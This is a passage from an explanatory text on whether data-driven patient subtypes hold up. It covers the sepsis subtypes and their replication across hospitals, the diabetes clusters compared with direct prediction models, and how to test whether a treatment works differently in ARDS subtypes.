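$S$ is the number of pairs of patients that are together in both groupings, $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of pairs that are together in each grouping, and $\binom{n}{2}=n(n-1)/2$ is the number of pairs among $n$ patients. $E$ is the value of $S$ expected by chance. The 100 patients make 4,950 pairs. Each grouping puts 2,450 of them together, and 1,400 are together in both, compared with about 1,213 expected by chance. The index is 187/1,237, or about 0.15. Like kappa, it is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, but values in between are not interchangeable, since the same table gives a kappa of 0.40 and an index of 0.15.

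### The four sepsis subtypes

*Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis* (Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues, 2019) derived the alpha, beta, gamma and delta subtypes in a project called SENECA. The team began with 20,189 sepsis cases recorded between 2010 and 2012 at 12 hospitals in one Pennsylvania health system. For each of the 29 variables, they took the most abnormal value from the first six hours after the patient arrived. Many values were missing, so they used multiple imputation, which estimates each one from the patient's other measurements and repeats this to produce several completed datasets. They then applied consensus clustering with k-means and judged that four groups fitted best.

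| Subtype | Share of cases | Typical features | Deaths within 28 days, 2010–2012 | Deaths within 28 days, 2013–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 33% | Fewest abnormal results | 5% | 9% |
| Beta | 27% | Older, more chronic illness, poor kidney function | 13% | 11% |
| Gamma | 27% | More inflammation, fever, poor lung function | 24% | 9% |
| Delta | 13% | Liver damage, low blood pressure, high lactate | 40% | 29% |

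Latent class analysis of the original patients also favoured four groups, with profiles similar to those of the groups first found. The results changed little when the researchers dropped the variables with the most missing data or extended the six-hour window to twelve hours.

They then ran the clustering from scratch on 43,086 cases from 2013 and 2014 and again found four groups of similar size and character. This was a replication, but at the same 12 hospitals, and the researchers judged it by the number, sizes and profiles of the groups, not by how many patients kept their label. The death rates in the last column of the table give a reason for doubt, because gamma patients died almost five times as often as alpha patients in the first period but at the same rate in the second.

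Seymour and colleagues used the nearest-centroid rule to classify patients from elsewhere, including 583 people with sepsis from pneumonia and 4,737 participants in three randomised trials. All four subtypes appeared, with broadly similar features, and delta patients had the highest death rate in every dataset. The researchers took this as a sign that the subtypes were generalisable.

They also had some evidence from measurements not used in the clustering. Of 27 blood markers of the body's response to infection, 23 differed between subtypes in at least one study. The typical level of interleukin-6, a signalling protein that promotes inflammation, was three to eight times higher in delta than in alpha. However, patients with failing organs would tend to have more inflammation under any grouping. In one trial, dividing patients into quarters by an ordinary severity score gave about the same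 range of death rates as the four subtypes. The pattern of blood markers did differ between the two groupings, so the subtypes don't reflect severity alone.

Seymour and colleagues also simulated how the mix of subtypes might affect a trial's result. One of the three trials had compared early goal-directed therapy, a protocol for supporting the circulation in septic shock, with other care and showed no benefit. The team redrew that trial's participants at random 10,000 times for each scenario, changing only the mix of subtypes. With the original mix, none of the simulated trials showed a benefit and 15% showed harm. When most patients were alpha, 35% showed a benefit, and when half were delta, more than 60% showed harm. Varying the mix of severity scores instead had a smaller effect.

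This could explain why sepsis trials often contradict one another, but the simulations assume that the differences between subtypes in the original trial were not due to chance. A standard test found significant differences in that trial but not in the other two. The researchers did not correct for having run many tests, and they called the findings exploratory. The 2026 review *Clinical subphenotypes and molecular endotypes in sepsis* lists other reported differences, including a benefit in gamma patients from activated protein C, a drug that affects clotting and inflammation.

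### The subtypes in other hospitals

*Clinical subtypes in critically ill patients with sepsis* (2025) covers 52,226 intensive-care patients in the Netherlands and the United States. When the researchers assigned these patients to subtypes using the original centroids, alpha and beta each made up 6% or less of patients in three Dutch cohorts, while gamma made up 49–65% and delta 26–48%. In the American cohort, from Boston, each subtype had about a quarter of the patients. Assigning patients to old centroids gives every patient a label even if the old groups fit badly, but lopsided sizes like the Dutch ones can show a bad fit. Alpha might have been rare in the Dutch cohorts because intensive-care patients are sicker than those arriving at an emergency department, but the Boston patients were in intensive care too. The risk of death for alpha, gamma and delta patients also differed between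 the cohorts.

The researchers also ran k-means again in one Dutch cohort and the Boston one, and found "moderate overlap" with the original subtypes. Delta was the easiest to identify. A formula using three blood tests picked out the patients assigned to delta by the centroids, with an accuracy of 86% in the Dutch cohort and 83% in Boston. *The use of logic for machine learning models in sepsis* (2026) describes a similar search for simple rules, tested on 1,027 more patients who had been labelled by their nearest published centroid. Such work can show that a few tests can replace 29 variables, but not that delta is a real subtype, because the researchers check the formula against labels that come from the centroids.

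Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues published the most direct test, *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, in June 2026. With help from the original SENECA team, they reran its method on 48,246 emergency admissions: 30,865 in Stockholm, 15,575 in Oxford and 1,806 in Oslo. They used the same definition of sepsis, six-hour window and, as far as possible, 29 variables. Oslo lacked three of the variables, and all three sites had to replace the count of immature white blood cells with a related measure. At each site, the team derived four new groups, matched them to the closest SENECA subtypes, and compared each patient's new label with the one based on the SENECA centroids.

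| Site | Cohen's kappa | Adjusted Rand Index |
|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Oslo | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Oxford | 0.40 | 0.26 |

If all four groups were the same size, kappas in this range would mean that only 49% to 55% of patients kept their subtype, compared with 25% by chance. Yoon and colleagues concluded that the four subtypes do not generalise to these hospitals.

The groups from the three sites did not match each other closely either. When the team sorted the Stockholm patients with four sets of centroids, one from each site and one from SENECA, only 41% of patients received the same label from all four. Stockholm's groups matched Oxford's better (Adjusted Rand Index 0.57) than Oslo's (0.32) or SENECA's (0.30). Stockholm and Oxford also both had a group of older patients with kidney trouble and inflammation, a younger group with low blood counts, and a group with liver damage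 and high lactate. These two large sites seem to have partly replicated each other, though it is fair to say, as Yoon and colleagues do, that there was no clear pattern across all three.

Gamma matched its original description least closely. In the original study, it was the subtype with fever, inflammation and low albumin, a blood protein. When Yoon and colleagues applied the SENECA centroids to their own patients, those features were spread over beta, gamma and delta. Delta kept more of its original features, including high lactate and signs of liver damage in the Stockholm and Oxford patients.

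Yoon and colleagues find it seemingly paradoxical that the subtypes had passed an earlier check in trial participants and pneumonia patients, who resembled the original patients less than Yoon's patients did. Much of the explanation is that Seymour's team had only assigned the patients in those earlier datasets to the old centroids, which was bound to return the subtypes in some form.

The differences in mortality between the groups did carry over. Death rates across the four groups ranged from 5% to 33% in Stockholm, 7% to 21% in Oxford and 10% to 44% in Oslo. As with the two halves of a bell curve, these differences are weak evidence for the subtypes, because Seymour and colleagues chose the 29 variables partly for their known association with the onset or outcome of sepsis. Yoon and colleagues also say they would expect any such partition to produce groups with different death rates.

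### Why the groups changed

Missing data could explain the disagreement with SENECA's groups. In the SENECA data, 21 of the 29 variables were missing for more than a fifth of patients, and 12 of those were missing for more than half. The corresponding number was 13 in Stockholm and 8 in Oxford. Doctors order tests partly because of what they suspect, so the gaps follow local habits, and imputation may make those habits look like features of the patients. But SENECA's groups changed little when the team left out the variables with the most gaps. Oslo had the most complete data of any site, yet its agreement with SENECA was no better than Oxford's. Oslo's three absent variables can't be the main problem either, since Stockholm had all 29 and a lower kappa.

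Yoon and colleagues looked only for four groups, because they were testing a claim about four. If sepsis had, say, six distinct forms, k-means would have to merge some of them, and it might merge different ones in Stockholm and Pittsburgh. Sepsis could then still have subtypes, but not the four that SENECA proposed. Randomness in the clustering could also have contributed to the difference, although consensus clustering was used to reduce it.

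Another possible cause is that hospitals see patients at different stages of the illness. These studies measure time from when a patient reaches the hospital, not from when the infection begins. A patient who arrives on the first day may have a fever and a fast pulse, but two days later the same person might have failing kidneys. If people in one city seek help sooner, or wait longer to be seen, an algorithm could find different groups there even if the disease were identical. This would also mean that some "subtypes" are phases that one patient can pass through. Yoon and colleagues suggest using measurements that follow patients over time, but note that this has difficulties too, such as sparser data.

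The remaining explanation is that sepsis varies continuously and the algorithm cuts it in arbitrary places. A shift in severity between hospitals, like the one in the example with seven patients, can't account for the result, because Yoon and colleagues rescaled every measurement to have the same average and spread at each site. But the shape of the data can still differ. If slight differences between two hospitals led the algorithm to cut MacQueen's disk along diameters 54 degrees apart, the two cuts together would divide it into four slices, two with 15% of the patients each and two with 35% each. These are the numbers in the worked table above, so two hospitals with practically identical patients and no groups would have a kappa of 0.40.

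The low kappas could also come from real groups that were poorly measured, so they don't prove that the patients lie on a continuum. But a continuum would explain why the groups always differ in mortality, why the sickest group is the easiest to recognise, and why the boundaries between the others keep moving. Clustering does sometimes find groups that recur in new patients, such as two lung-injury subtypes and a set of diabetes clusters.

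### Axes instead of groups

One proposed alternative to sorting patients into groups is to describe them on continuous scales. In 2023 researchers applied 27 clustering schemes to 63,547 sepsis patients from six cohorts and found that the groups recurred only modestly, which Yoon and colleagues cite as consistent with their own result. The 2023 team then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which patients differ most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The correlations among the measurements were similar in all six cohorts. The first two directions, or "disease axes", corresponded to shock and to body-wide inflammation. Each patient has a position on both axes and can be high on one, both or neither.

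This is what one would expect if sepsis were continuous, because measurements can vary together in the same way at different hospitals even when clustering divides the patients differently. Principal component analysis returns axes for any dataset, just as k-means returns groups, so the evidence is that the axes agree between cohorts. Placing patients along these axes also avoids having to assign those at the edge of a cluster to one group. Doctors can then choose a separate cut-off for each drug and change it when new trial results come in.

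Yoon and colleagues do not want to abandon subtypes based on routine data yet. They want statistical methods that allow for the randomness of clustering, and they doubt that adding more kinds of data will help, since each new set of measurements makes the result harder to validate. Rival teams can also classify the same patients. In *A consensus blood transcriptomic framework for sepsis* (2025), three teams with competing subtypes based on gene activity in the blood each labelled the same 1,122 samples, and the collaboration arrived at three shared subtypes. This makes disagreements easier to see than when each team reports on its own patients. However, even if the teams agreed, they could all be dividing one continuum in similar places.

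### Clustering steered by outcomes

Other researchers want the algorithm to look for groups that matter to doctors. Tsai, Limbud and colleagues (2026), in *NPCNet*, trained a neural network on 19,834 sepsis cases from intensive care in Boston. The network turns the first six hours of each patient's record into a point in an abstract space, where the clustering then takes place. Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

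$$L=\lambda_1 L_{rec}+\lambda_2 L_{clustering}+\lambda_3 L_{navigator}$$

The first penalty is for losing information from the record, and the second is for points that lie far from their cluster's centroid. The third is based on whether each patient left the hospital alive. It penalises the network for failing to predict this outcome and for placing a patient closer to someone with the opposite outcome than to someone with the same one.

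Tsai and colleagues fixed the number of groups at four, following earlier studies. Hospital mortality in the four groups was 1.4%, 8.1%, 21.3% and 46.2%. But the training had pulled survivors together and pushed them away from those who died, so the difference in mortality isn't independent evidence that the groups are real. The 2016 depression study was circular in the same way.

The method may still be useful for prediction. The researchers kept a fifth of the data out of training, and the network assigned patients to groups without data on their later outcomes. Organ failure still progressed differently between the groups over the next 18 hours, even among patients who had started with similar organ-failure scores, which is good evidence that the network can forecast deterioration. A single continuous risk score might do so equally well. The compactness of the clusters is only weak evidence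 against this, because the network was trained to make them compact.

Steering also makes the groups depend on the target that the researchers choose. *Prediction-guided clustering for sepsis phenotyping* (2026) describes how a network trained on several clinical prediction tasks led to six groups in both a Dutch and an American database. The names are also confusing, because Tsai and colleagues reuse SENECA's letters alpha to delta, but their beta is the group that most resembles SENECA's alpha. Their own alpha consists of patients who arrive very ill and nearly all survive.

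Tsai and colleagues applied the trained NPCNet unchanged to 13,660 cases from a database covering more than 200 American hospitals. The groups again differed in mortality and in the course of organ failure, so the network's predictions seem to hold for new patients. To test whether the groups themselves recur, researchers would have to train the network again on other patients and compare the labels. The findings about treatment were not replicated. In Boston, each hour's delay in starting a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, was associated with 32% higher odds of death in alpha patients and about 16% higher odds in beta and delta patients. In the larger database, the association was not significant in any of the four groups, which Tsai and colleagues attribute to incomplete records of drug infusions.

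## Testing whether the categories beat simpler descriptions

A subtype can reappear in many hospitals and still add nothing useful to what doctors know from the patient's age and ordinary test results. Researchers can check this by comparing the subtype with a simpler description on the same task, such as predicting kidney disease or choosing a drug. They have done this repeatedly with a set of diabetes clusters.

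### Five clusters of diabetes

Doctors diagnose diabetes from high blood sugar and usually divide it into two types. In type 1, the immune system attacks the cells that make insulin. Type 2 covers most other patients, who differ greatly from one another. Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues (2018), in *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes*, looked for finer divisions among 8,980 newly diagnosed adults in southern Sweden. They used six variables:

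- antibodies that indicate an immune attack on the insulin-producing cells
- age at diagnosis
- body mass index (BMI)
- HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin with sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months
- an estimate of how well the patient's cells produce insulin
- an estimate of how strongly the patient's body resists insulin

The last two, known as HOMA2 measures, are calculated from fasting blood sugar and a by-product of insulin production. The team put patients with the antibodies in their own cluster and used k-means to divide the rest into four.

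| Cluster | Share of patients | Typical features |
|---|---|---|
| Severe autoimmune | 6% | Antibodies, early onset, little insulin |
| Severe insulin-deficient | 18% | Similar, but without the antibodies |
| Severe insulin-resistant | 15% | High BMI, strong resistance to insulin |
| Mild obesity-related | 22% | High BMI without strong resistance |
| Mild age-related | 39% | Older, with only modest abnormalities |

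The clusters differed in their complications. After the team adjusted for age and sex, patients in the insulin-resistant cluster were more than three times as likely as those in the age-related cluster to develop moderately severe kidney disease. Early eye damage was most common in the insulin-deficient cluster. The risk of heart attacks and strokes did not differ significantly between clusters after the same adjustment for age and sex. Ahlqvist and colleagues hoped that the clusters would help doctors target early treatment, but said they could not yet claim that the clusters had different causes.

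At least 22 studies of about 88,000 people have reported the four type 2 diabetes clusters, according to *Type 2 diabetes subtypes for precision medicine* (Mori, Herder and colleagues, 2026). But many of these studies assigned patients to the Swedish centroids or set the algorithm to find four groups. The paper also cites a count of 43 replication studies. Only 18 of them let the number of clusters vary, and only seven of those 18 found the same four.

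Even successful replications may not be evidence of separate groups. Aoki, Hamrén and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing reproducibility and utility of clustering of patients with type 2 diabetes*, simulated 100,000 patients from a single smooth distribution and applied the Swedish clustering procedure to them. Three of the four profiles appeared even when the measurements were uncorrelated. All four appeared when the team added a correlation of 0.5 between HbA1c and fasting blood sugar, plus weaker correlations between BMI and insulin and between age at diagnosis and HbA1c. Most groups of diabetes patients probably have similar correlations, so the clusters could recur around the world without being separate diseases.

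### What a label throws away

A few months after the Swedish paper appeared, Maarten van Smeden, Frank Harrell and Darren Dahly objected in a letter, *Novel diabetes subgroups* (2018). They argued that researchers would probably do better to predict outcomes directly from the measurements than to sort patients into groups first. Harrell has since written that the clusters are probably "just inefficient prognostic stratification", meaning a wasteful way of dividing patients by risk.

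The waste can be written down exactly. Let $s$ be the best prediction of an outcome that anyone could make from a patient's measurements, and let $g$ be the cluster label calculated from the same measurements. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(s)=\mathrm{Var}\big(E[s\mid g]\big)+E\big[\mathrm{Var}(s\mid g)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the variation between the clusters' average predictions, and the second is the variation among patients within a cluster. The label captures only the first. Since the second term can't be negative, the label can't predict better than the measurements, and it predicts equally well only if everyone in a cluster has the same expected outcome.

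Replacing a measurement with groups doesn't always lose much information. If risk rises in a straight line with one normally distributed measurement, splitting patients into two halves keeps 64% of the predictable variation, and the best four groups keep 88%. But the four diabetes clusters summarise five measurements at once, so they divide each one more crudely. The same clusters also have to predict every outcome, including those that depend mainly on a measurement that hardly affects the clustering.

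The loss is most obvious at the edge of a cluster. Mori and colleagues describe two women, both diagnosed at 58, with the same HbA1c, insulin production and insulin resistance. One has a BMI of 30.0 and the other 30.5, yet the nearest-centroid rule puts the first in the age-related cluster and the second in the obesity-related one. Such borderline cases seem common. In a German study of 859 patients, the median certainty of assignment was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

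In practice, good clusters could still predict better than a bad direct model. The formula concerns the best possible prediction, but a real model may leave out an important variable or fit a straight line to a curved relationship. Researchers therefore have to compare the two on data.

### Predicting the course of the disease

Dennis, Shields and colleagues (2019), in *Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes*, made this comparison using data from two drug trials. The first, ADOPT, followed newly diagnosed patients for up to five years. The team reran the clustering on about 4,000 of these patients and found groups with the same profiles as the Swedish ones, so they could use the same names.

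However, the match was looser than it sounds. When Dennis and colleagues assigned the ADOPT patients to the original Swedish centroids, only 58% received the same label as in the fresh run. If the clusters had similar sizes both times, the kappa is roughly 0.45, not far above the 0.32 to 0.40 for which Yoon and colleagues rejected the sepsis subtypes. The diabetes clusters have a better reputation partly because researchers have usually judged them by their average profiles rather than by whether individual patients keep their labels. ADOPT did exclude people with very high blood sugar, which would have moved the cluster boundaries.

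Dennis and colleagues then tested how well the clusters predicted the worsening of blood sugar, measured as the change in HbA1c from the first year to the fifth. The clusters explained 8% of the variation (R² = 0.08), and age at diagnosis alone explained 9%. In the second trial, RECORD, each explained 5%. Age was one of the variables used to make the clusters, so the other measurements and the clustering added nothing to this prediction. Both the clusters and age predicted poorly, leaving more than 90% of the variation unexplained.

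For kidney disease, the team compared the clusters with baseline kidney function, which a routine blood test measures by estimating how fast the kidneys filter blood. The test had an R² of 0.18, compared with 0.01 for the clusters. The insulin-resistant cluster had about twice the kidney risk of the insulin-deficient one before adjustment for baseline function, but nearly the same risk afterwards. The clusters therefore add little to a test that doctors already do. This comparison doesn't measure how much information grouping loses, because kidney function was not one of the six Swedish variables.

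The kidney comparison favours the blood test in one respect. Patients counted as having kidney disease once their filtration rate fell below 60, and someone who starts at 65 is closer to that threshold than someone who starts at 100. But the clusters also did not differ in how long patients took to lose 30% of their initial function, a measure on which a low starting point gives the blood test no such advantage. A more serious limitation is that ADOPT excluded people whose kidneys were already impaired and recorded only 80 new cases. The Swedish team did not know how many patients already had kidney disease at diagnosis, so some of the high risk in its insulin-resistant cluster may have been existing damage.

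Lugner, Gudbjörnsdottir and colleagues (2021), in *Comparison between data-driven clusters and models based on clinical features*, measured the loss more cleanly by using the same variables to form clusters and to predict outcomes directly in a standard model. The variables were nine routine measurements from 114,231 Swedes with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes. The researchers measured prediction by concordance, the proportion of pairs of patients in which the one with the higher predicted risk has the event first. Random guessing would score 0.5. For deaths, four clusters scored 0.66 and the standard model scored 0.77. Both scores were the same for heart attacks, strokes and related events. Increasing the number of clusters to seven barely improved prediction.

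Age probably explains much of the gap. The oldest of Lugner's four clusters had an average age at diagnosis of 71.5, with a standard deviation of 9 years. A 62-year-old and an 80-year-old could easily both belong to it, and the cluster model would give them the same risk of dying.

Lugner and colleagues lacked the two HOMA2 measures, which seem to be essential for identifying the insulin-resistant cluster. Aoki and colleagues had them for patients with both diabetes and heart disease, but the clusters still did no better than ordinary risk scores. In predicting heart attacks, strokes and deaths from these causes, concordance was 0.566 for the clusters and 0.573 for a standard heart-risk score. For declining kidney function, it was 0.540 for the clusters and 0.616 for a standard kidney classification. The kidney classification did better because it uses kidney tests, which the clusters omit.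 This result doesn't show that continuous measurements predict better than categories, because both standard scores also sort patients into four risk bands.

### Choosing a drug

Clusters that predict complications poorly might still help doctors choose treatments. ADOPT had randomly assigned patients to metformin, a sulfonylurea or a thiazolidinedione, which are three types of drug for lowering blood sugar. Dennis and colleagues found that patients in the insulin-resistant cluster did best on the thiazolidinedione, a drug that reduces insulin resistance, and those in the age-related cluster did best on the sulfonylurea. (How researchers test such differences between groups is the subject of the next section.)

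The team then used ADOPT to build two rules for choosing a drug, one based on the patient's cluster and the other on sex, age at diagnosis, BMI and HbA1c. The cluster rule explained 15–20% of the variation in HbA1c on treatment, while the rule using the four clinical features explained 32–35%, depending on the drug. But a model can score well on this measure just by predicting that people who start with high blood sugar will still have fairly high blood sugar later, which doesn't help in choosing between drugs.

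Dennis and colleagues therefore tested the rules on 4,057 patients in RECORD, another trial that had assigned drugs at random. By chance, some patients had received a drug that a rule would have recommended, while others had received one that it predicted would be clearly worse. Over three years, HbA1c was 0.16 percentage points lower in the first group than in the second with the cluster rule, and 0.36 points lower with the four-feature rule. The two rules mark different patients as being on the wrong drug, so the comparison depends partly on how large a predicted disadvantage counts as clearly worse, but the four-feature rule did better at every threshold the team tried.

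A trial like RECORD can only compare groups of patients, because each person receives one of the drugs and nobody sees how he or she would have done on another. In a crossover trial, each participant takes every drug in turn. Suppose that $a_i$ stands for everything about patient $i$ that affects blood sugar on any drug, $t_d(x_i)$ for the effect of drug $d$ on someone with that patient's measurements, and $e_{id}$ for chance variation. The patient's HbA1c on drug $d$ is then

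$$y_{id}=a_i+t_d(x_i)+e_{id}$$

When researchers subtract a patient's result on one drug from the result on another, $a_i$ disappears, leaving the difference between the two drugs for that patient, plus noise. A rule for choosing drugs has to predict this difference. A model can no longer score well by recognising who tends to have high blood sugar. Each patient also serves as their own comparison, so the trial can be much smaller.

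Güdemann, Angwin and colleagues (2026), in *To Cluster or Not to Cluster?*, used such a trial to compare the clusters with a model based on routine clinical features. It included 309 people who had each taken sitagliptin, canagliflozin and pioglitazone. According to the trial's protocol, *TriMaster*, participants took each drug for 16 weeks in random order, and neither they nor their doctors knew which drug it was. Without the random order, a general improvement or decline over the year could look like an effect of whichever drug came last. Sixteen weeks is long enough for HbA1c to reflect mostly the current drug.

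Choosing the drug with the routine-features model lowered HbA1c by 0.27 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.35), compared with 0.16 points (0.07 to 0.25) when choosing by cluster. The model's recommendations brought a significant benefit in every comparison between two drugs, whereas the clusters did so only for canagliflozin versus pioglitazone in insulin-resistant patients. The clusters clearly contain some information about which patients respond to which drug, but routine features from the same clinic visit can provide more. The difference of 0.11 points is small, though, and its size is uncertain because the intervals overlap.

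Güdemann and colleagues tested two other approaches, and both did worse. Genetic scores for different pathways to diabetes had at most a modest association with the best choice of drug. The other approach had no association with treatment response. It uses nine variables to place patients on a tree-like structure, according to Misra, Wagner and colleagues (2023) in *Precision subclassification of type 2 diabetes*. The tree is continuous, so avoiding hard groups isn't enough to predict treatment response. The successful model was built to predict the outcome of interest.

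The 2026 paper shares four of the 2019 paper's five authors, so the evidence about choosing drugs comes largely from one research group. The evidence about predicting complications comes from more groups. Mori and colleagues report that a Norwegian study also found that individual risk factors predicted complications at least as well as the clusters did.

A crossover trial works well for comparing drugs' short-term effects on blood sugar because the drugs act within weeks and their effects wear off. It could not show which drug prevents kidney failure, because kidney failure takes years to develop and can't be undone before the patient tries the next drug.

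### Harrell's check on the labels

Harrell proposes a way to measure how much predictive information a set of labels loses. It uses the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the observed outcomes are under a given model with how probable they are under a model with no predictors:

$$LR=2\,(\ln L_{\text{model}}-\ln L_{\text{no predictors}})$$

A higher value means that the predictors contain more information about the outcome. The steps are:

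1. Predict the outcome from the cluster labels alone.
2. Predict it from each patient's distances to all the centroids.
3. Predict it from the labels and the distances together.
4. Calculate LR for each of the three models.
5. Calculate how much of the combined model's LR the distances add to the labels:

$$\frac{LR_{\text{both}}-LR_{\text{labels}}}{LR_{\text{both}}}$$

Suppose the labels score 60, the distances 95 and the two together 100. The result is 0.40, so using the labels alone loses 40% of the information. Adding the labels to the distances contributes only 5% of the combined score. If the loss had been 2%, patients within each cluster would be nearly interchangeable for this outcome, and doctors could use the labels without losing much information about it. Small differences may be due to chance, because adding four useless predictors raises LR by about four on average.

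The distances are also a summary, since four distances can't generally reproduce five measurements, so Harrell adds a second comparison that uses the known predictors of the outcome instead. If age and the usual blood tests score 150 and adding the labels raises this to 153, the labels have contributed 2%. He also recommends checking whether a few simple features are enough to predict the labels. Three features are nearly enough for the diabetes clusters. When Aoki and colleagues clustered on only HbA1c, age at diagnosis and insulin resistance, 79% of patients kept the same label.

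Li, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectories of clinical characteristics, complications and treatment choices in data-driven subgroups*, ran something close to this check on 9,199 Dutch and Scottish patients, with a median follow-up of 11 to 12 years. They made five clusters from age, BMI, HbA1c, HDL cholesterol and a marker of insulin production, and fitted models with the clusters, with the five measurements, and with both. The measurements fitted better than the clusters for every outcome except stroke, for which the clusters fitted slightly better, but not significantly so.

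But adding the clusters to the measurements significantly improved the fit for several outcomes, including the later course of BMI, HbA1c and blood pressure. A label calculated from five measurements can't contain information that the five lack, so the likely explanation is that the direct models were too simple. If a high BMI matters more in younger patients, for example, a model that gives BMI and age separate straight-line effects will miss this, and a label for young people with obesity will partly correct the error. Researchers could also correct it by letting the direct model use curves and combinations of variables. Li and colleagues conclude that clusters should complement the measurements, not replace them.

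### The case for keeping the clusters

Some defenders of new categories argue that the categories don't need to outperform simpler measurements. *Subtypes of Type 2 Diabetes and Prediabetes* (2025), a study of mortality among South Asians, explains that its clusters were meant to combine several aspects of the disease and were "not intended to outperform individual biomarkers". The researchers did not adjust the clusters' death rates for HbA1c or insulin production, because those measurements define the clusters. That is reasonable if the aim is to describe patients, but it means that the differences in mortality can't show that the clusters add anything to the measurements.

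A stronger defence is that the clusters may point to different mechanisms, which a prediction model doesn't have to identify. A gene variant associated with type 2 diabetes was more common than normal in three of the four type 2 clusters but not in the insulin-resistant one, and this difference remained significant after Ahlqvist corrected for 77 tests. *A novel diabetes typology* (Herder and Roden, 2022) adds that the insulin-resistant cluster generally has the highest levels of inflammatory markers. Of 23 markers that differed between clusters, three still differed after adjustment for the variables that defined the clusters.

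These findings suggest that the mix of causes varies between clusters, but not that each cluster has its own cause. The insulin-resistant cluster also has high estimated insulin production, so it would tend to contain fewer people with genes that impair production even if the algorithm had merely divided a continuous range. Dennis and colleagues contrast the clusters with the rare forms of diabetes caused by a single gene. Doctors can identify those forms by sequencing, their causes don't overlap, and different forms need different treatments. No combination of age and BMI could replace the genetic diagnosis. The autoimmune cluster also has a known mechanism, but the antibody test identified its members before k-means ran.

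Herder and Roden also argue that a prediction model is useful for only one outcome at a time, whereas a cluster is informative about many. Patients in the insulin-resistant cluster can have fairly good blood sugar and still be at high risk of kidney and liver disease, so a doctor who looked only at HbA1c might undertreat them. *Factors Associated with Risk of Diabetic Complications in Novel Cluster-Based Diabetes Subgroups* (Tanabe, Saito and colleagues, 2020) found that among 1,520 Japanese patients, belonging to this cluster predicted diabetic kidney disease even after adjustment for other risk factors. This is some evidence that the clusters are better suited to predicting long-term complications than short-term changes in blood sugar. But in direct comparisons, such as those by Lugner's and Li's teams over years of follow-up, the measurements have usually predicted complications better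 too.

The long-term argument also depends on patients staying in their clusters. In Li's Scottish patients, 77% of the insulin-resistant cluster were still in it at every check over about the next eight years, compared with 8% of the insulin-deficient cluster. High HbA1c largely defines the insulin-deficient cluster, and treatment lowers HbA1c. A patient's label at diagnosis may therefore reflect how late the doctor found the disease as much as what kind it is.

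The last argument for the clusters is convenience, since five names are easier to remember and explain than a page of predicted risks. Herder and Roden also point out that a doctor ultimately has to choose between treating and not treating. But a cutoff on a calculated risk would serve that purpose too, as it does for high blood pressure. Assigning the cluster labels also requires an insulin-related blood test that many clinics don't do routinely, while the four-feature rule of 2019 needed only sex, age, BMI and HbA1c.

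Herder and Roden expect clusters to be easy to put into practice once randomised trials have shown that patients in different clusters respond differently to treatment. Misra and colleagues reviewed 62 studies of complex methods for subdividing type 2 diabetes and say researchers still need to test whether tailoring treatment to subtypes improves patients' outcomes.

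## Testing whether treatment works differently in each group

A subtype can predict very well which patients are likely to die and still be useless for predicting which patients a treatment will help. For example, if half the patients in one group die and a fifth of those in another, the label is good for prognosis. But if a drug does nothing in either group, the label doesn't help doctors decide who should take it.

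A difference in prognosis can also look like a difference in response to treatment. Suppose a drug prevents one in five deaths in both groups. If the death rate falls from 50% to 40% in the high-risk group and from 20% to 16% in the other, the reduction is 10 percentage points in the first group and 4 in the second. The high-risk patients have more to gain, but any measure of risk could have identified them, and the drug may work the same way in everyone. A treatment that helps one group and harms the other is harder to explain by risk alone.

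A treatment interaction is a difference between groups in how much a treatment helps or harms. The best-known reports of interactions with machine-made subtypes concern acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a form of lung failure in which fluid leaks into the lungs. Doctors diagnose it from low blood oxygen and shadows on both sides of a chest X-ray, if heart failure doesn't explain them. Reddy, Sinha and colleagues (2026) write in *Bedside identification of subphenotypes in acute respiratory failure (PHIND)* that no drug has proved effective against ARDS, except when COVID-19 is the cause. One possible reason is that trials mix patients who would benefit with patients who would not.

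### A difference between two differences

In 2014 researchers in San Francisco used latent class analysis to look for subtypes of ARDS in data from old trials. They found two. Patients in the hyperinflammatory subtype had more inflammatory proteins in their blood, lower blood pressure and more acidic blood than patients in the hypoinflammatory one. The researchers then turned to a trial called ALVEOLI, which had randomly assigned 549 patients to higher or lower levels of the pressure that a ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths. Neither level had reduced deaths overall. Within the subtypes, deaths over 90 days were as follows:

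| Subtype | Higher pressure | Lower pressure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypoinflammatory | 24% (48 of 202) | 16% (33 of 202) | +8 points |
| Hyperinflammatory | 42% (31 of 74) | 51% (36 of 71) | −9 points |

The interaction is the second difference minus the first:

$$I=(42-51)-(24-16)=-17$$

Higher pressure thus looks 17 percentage points better in the hyperinflammatory subtype than in the other (16 from the unrounded counts). The researchers compared odds of death and got a barely significant p-value of 0.049. Comparing percentages instead gives about 0.08 from the same counts. The evidence for this interaction is therefore marginal, even though the difference is very large.

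Still, the researchers found evidence that patients' response to pressure differed by subtype. When they replaced the subtype with a standard severity score, they found no sign that sicker patients responded differently.

### Why interactions need large trials

Suppose a trial assigns half of its $N$ patients to each treatment, and that $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome. The estimated effect of treatment then has a variance of

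$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{N}$$

To estimate an interaction, researchers must measure the effect separately in each subtype, using fewer patients each time, and then subtract one uncertain number from another. If a fraction $f$ of the patients belong to one subtype, the variance becomes

$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{N f(1-f)}$$

With two subtypes of equal size, a trial needs four times as many patients to detect a difference in treatment effect between them as to detect an overall effect of the same size. Uneven subtypes require even more patients. If 27% of patients are hyperinflammatory, the trial needs about five times as many.

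If 28% of patients die, a trial needs about 630 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point change in mortality from treatment. Detecting a 10-point difference in that effect between the subtypes would take about 3,200 patients. ALVEOLI, with 549 patients, had about a one in five chance of detecting such a difference.

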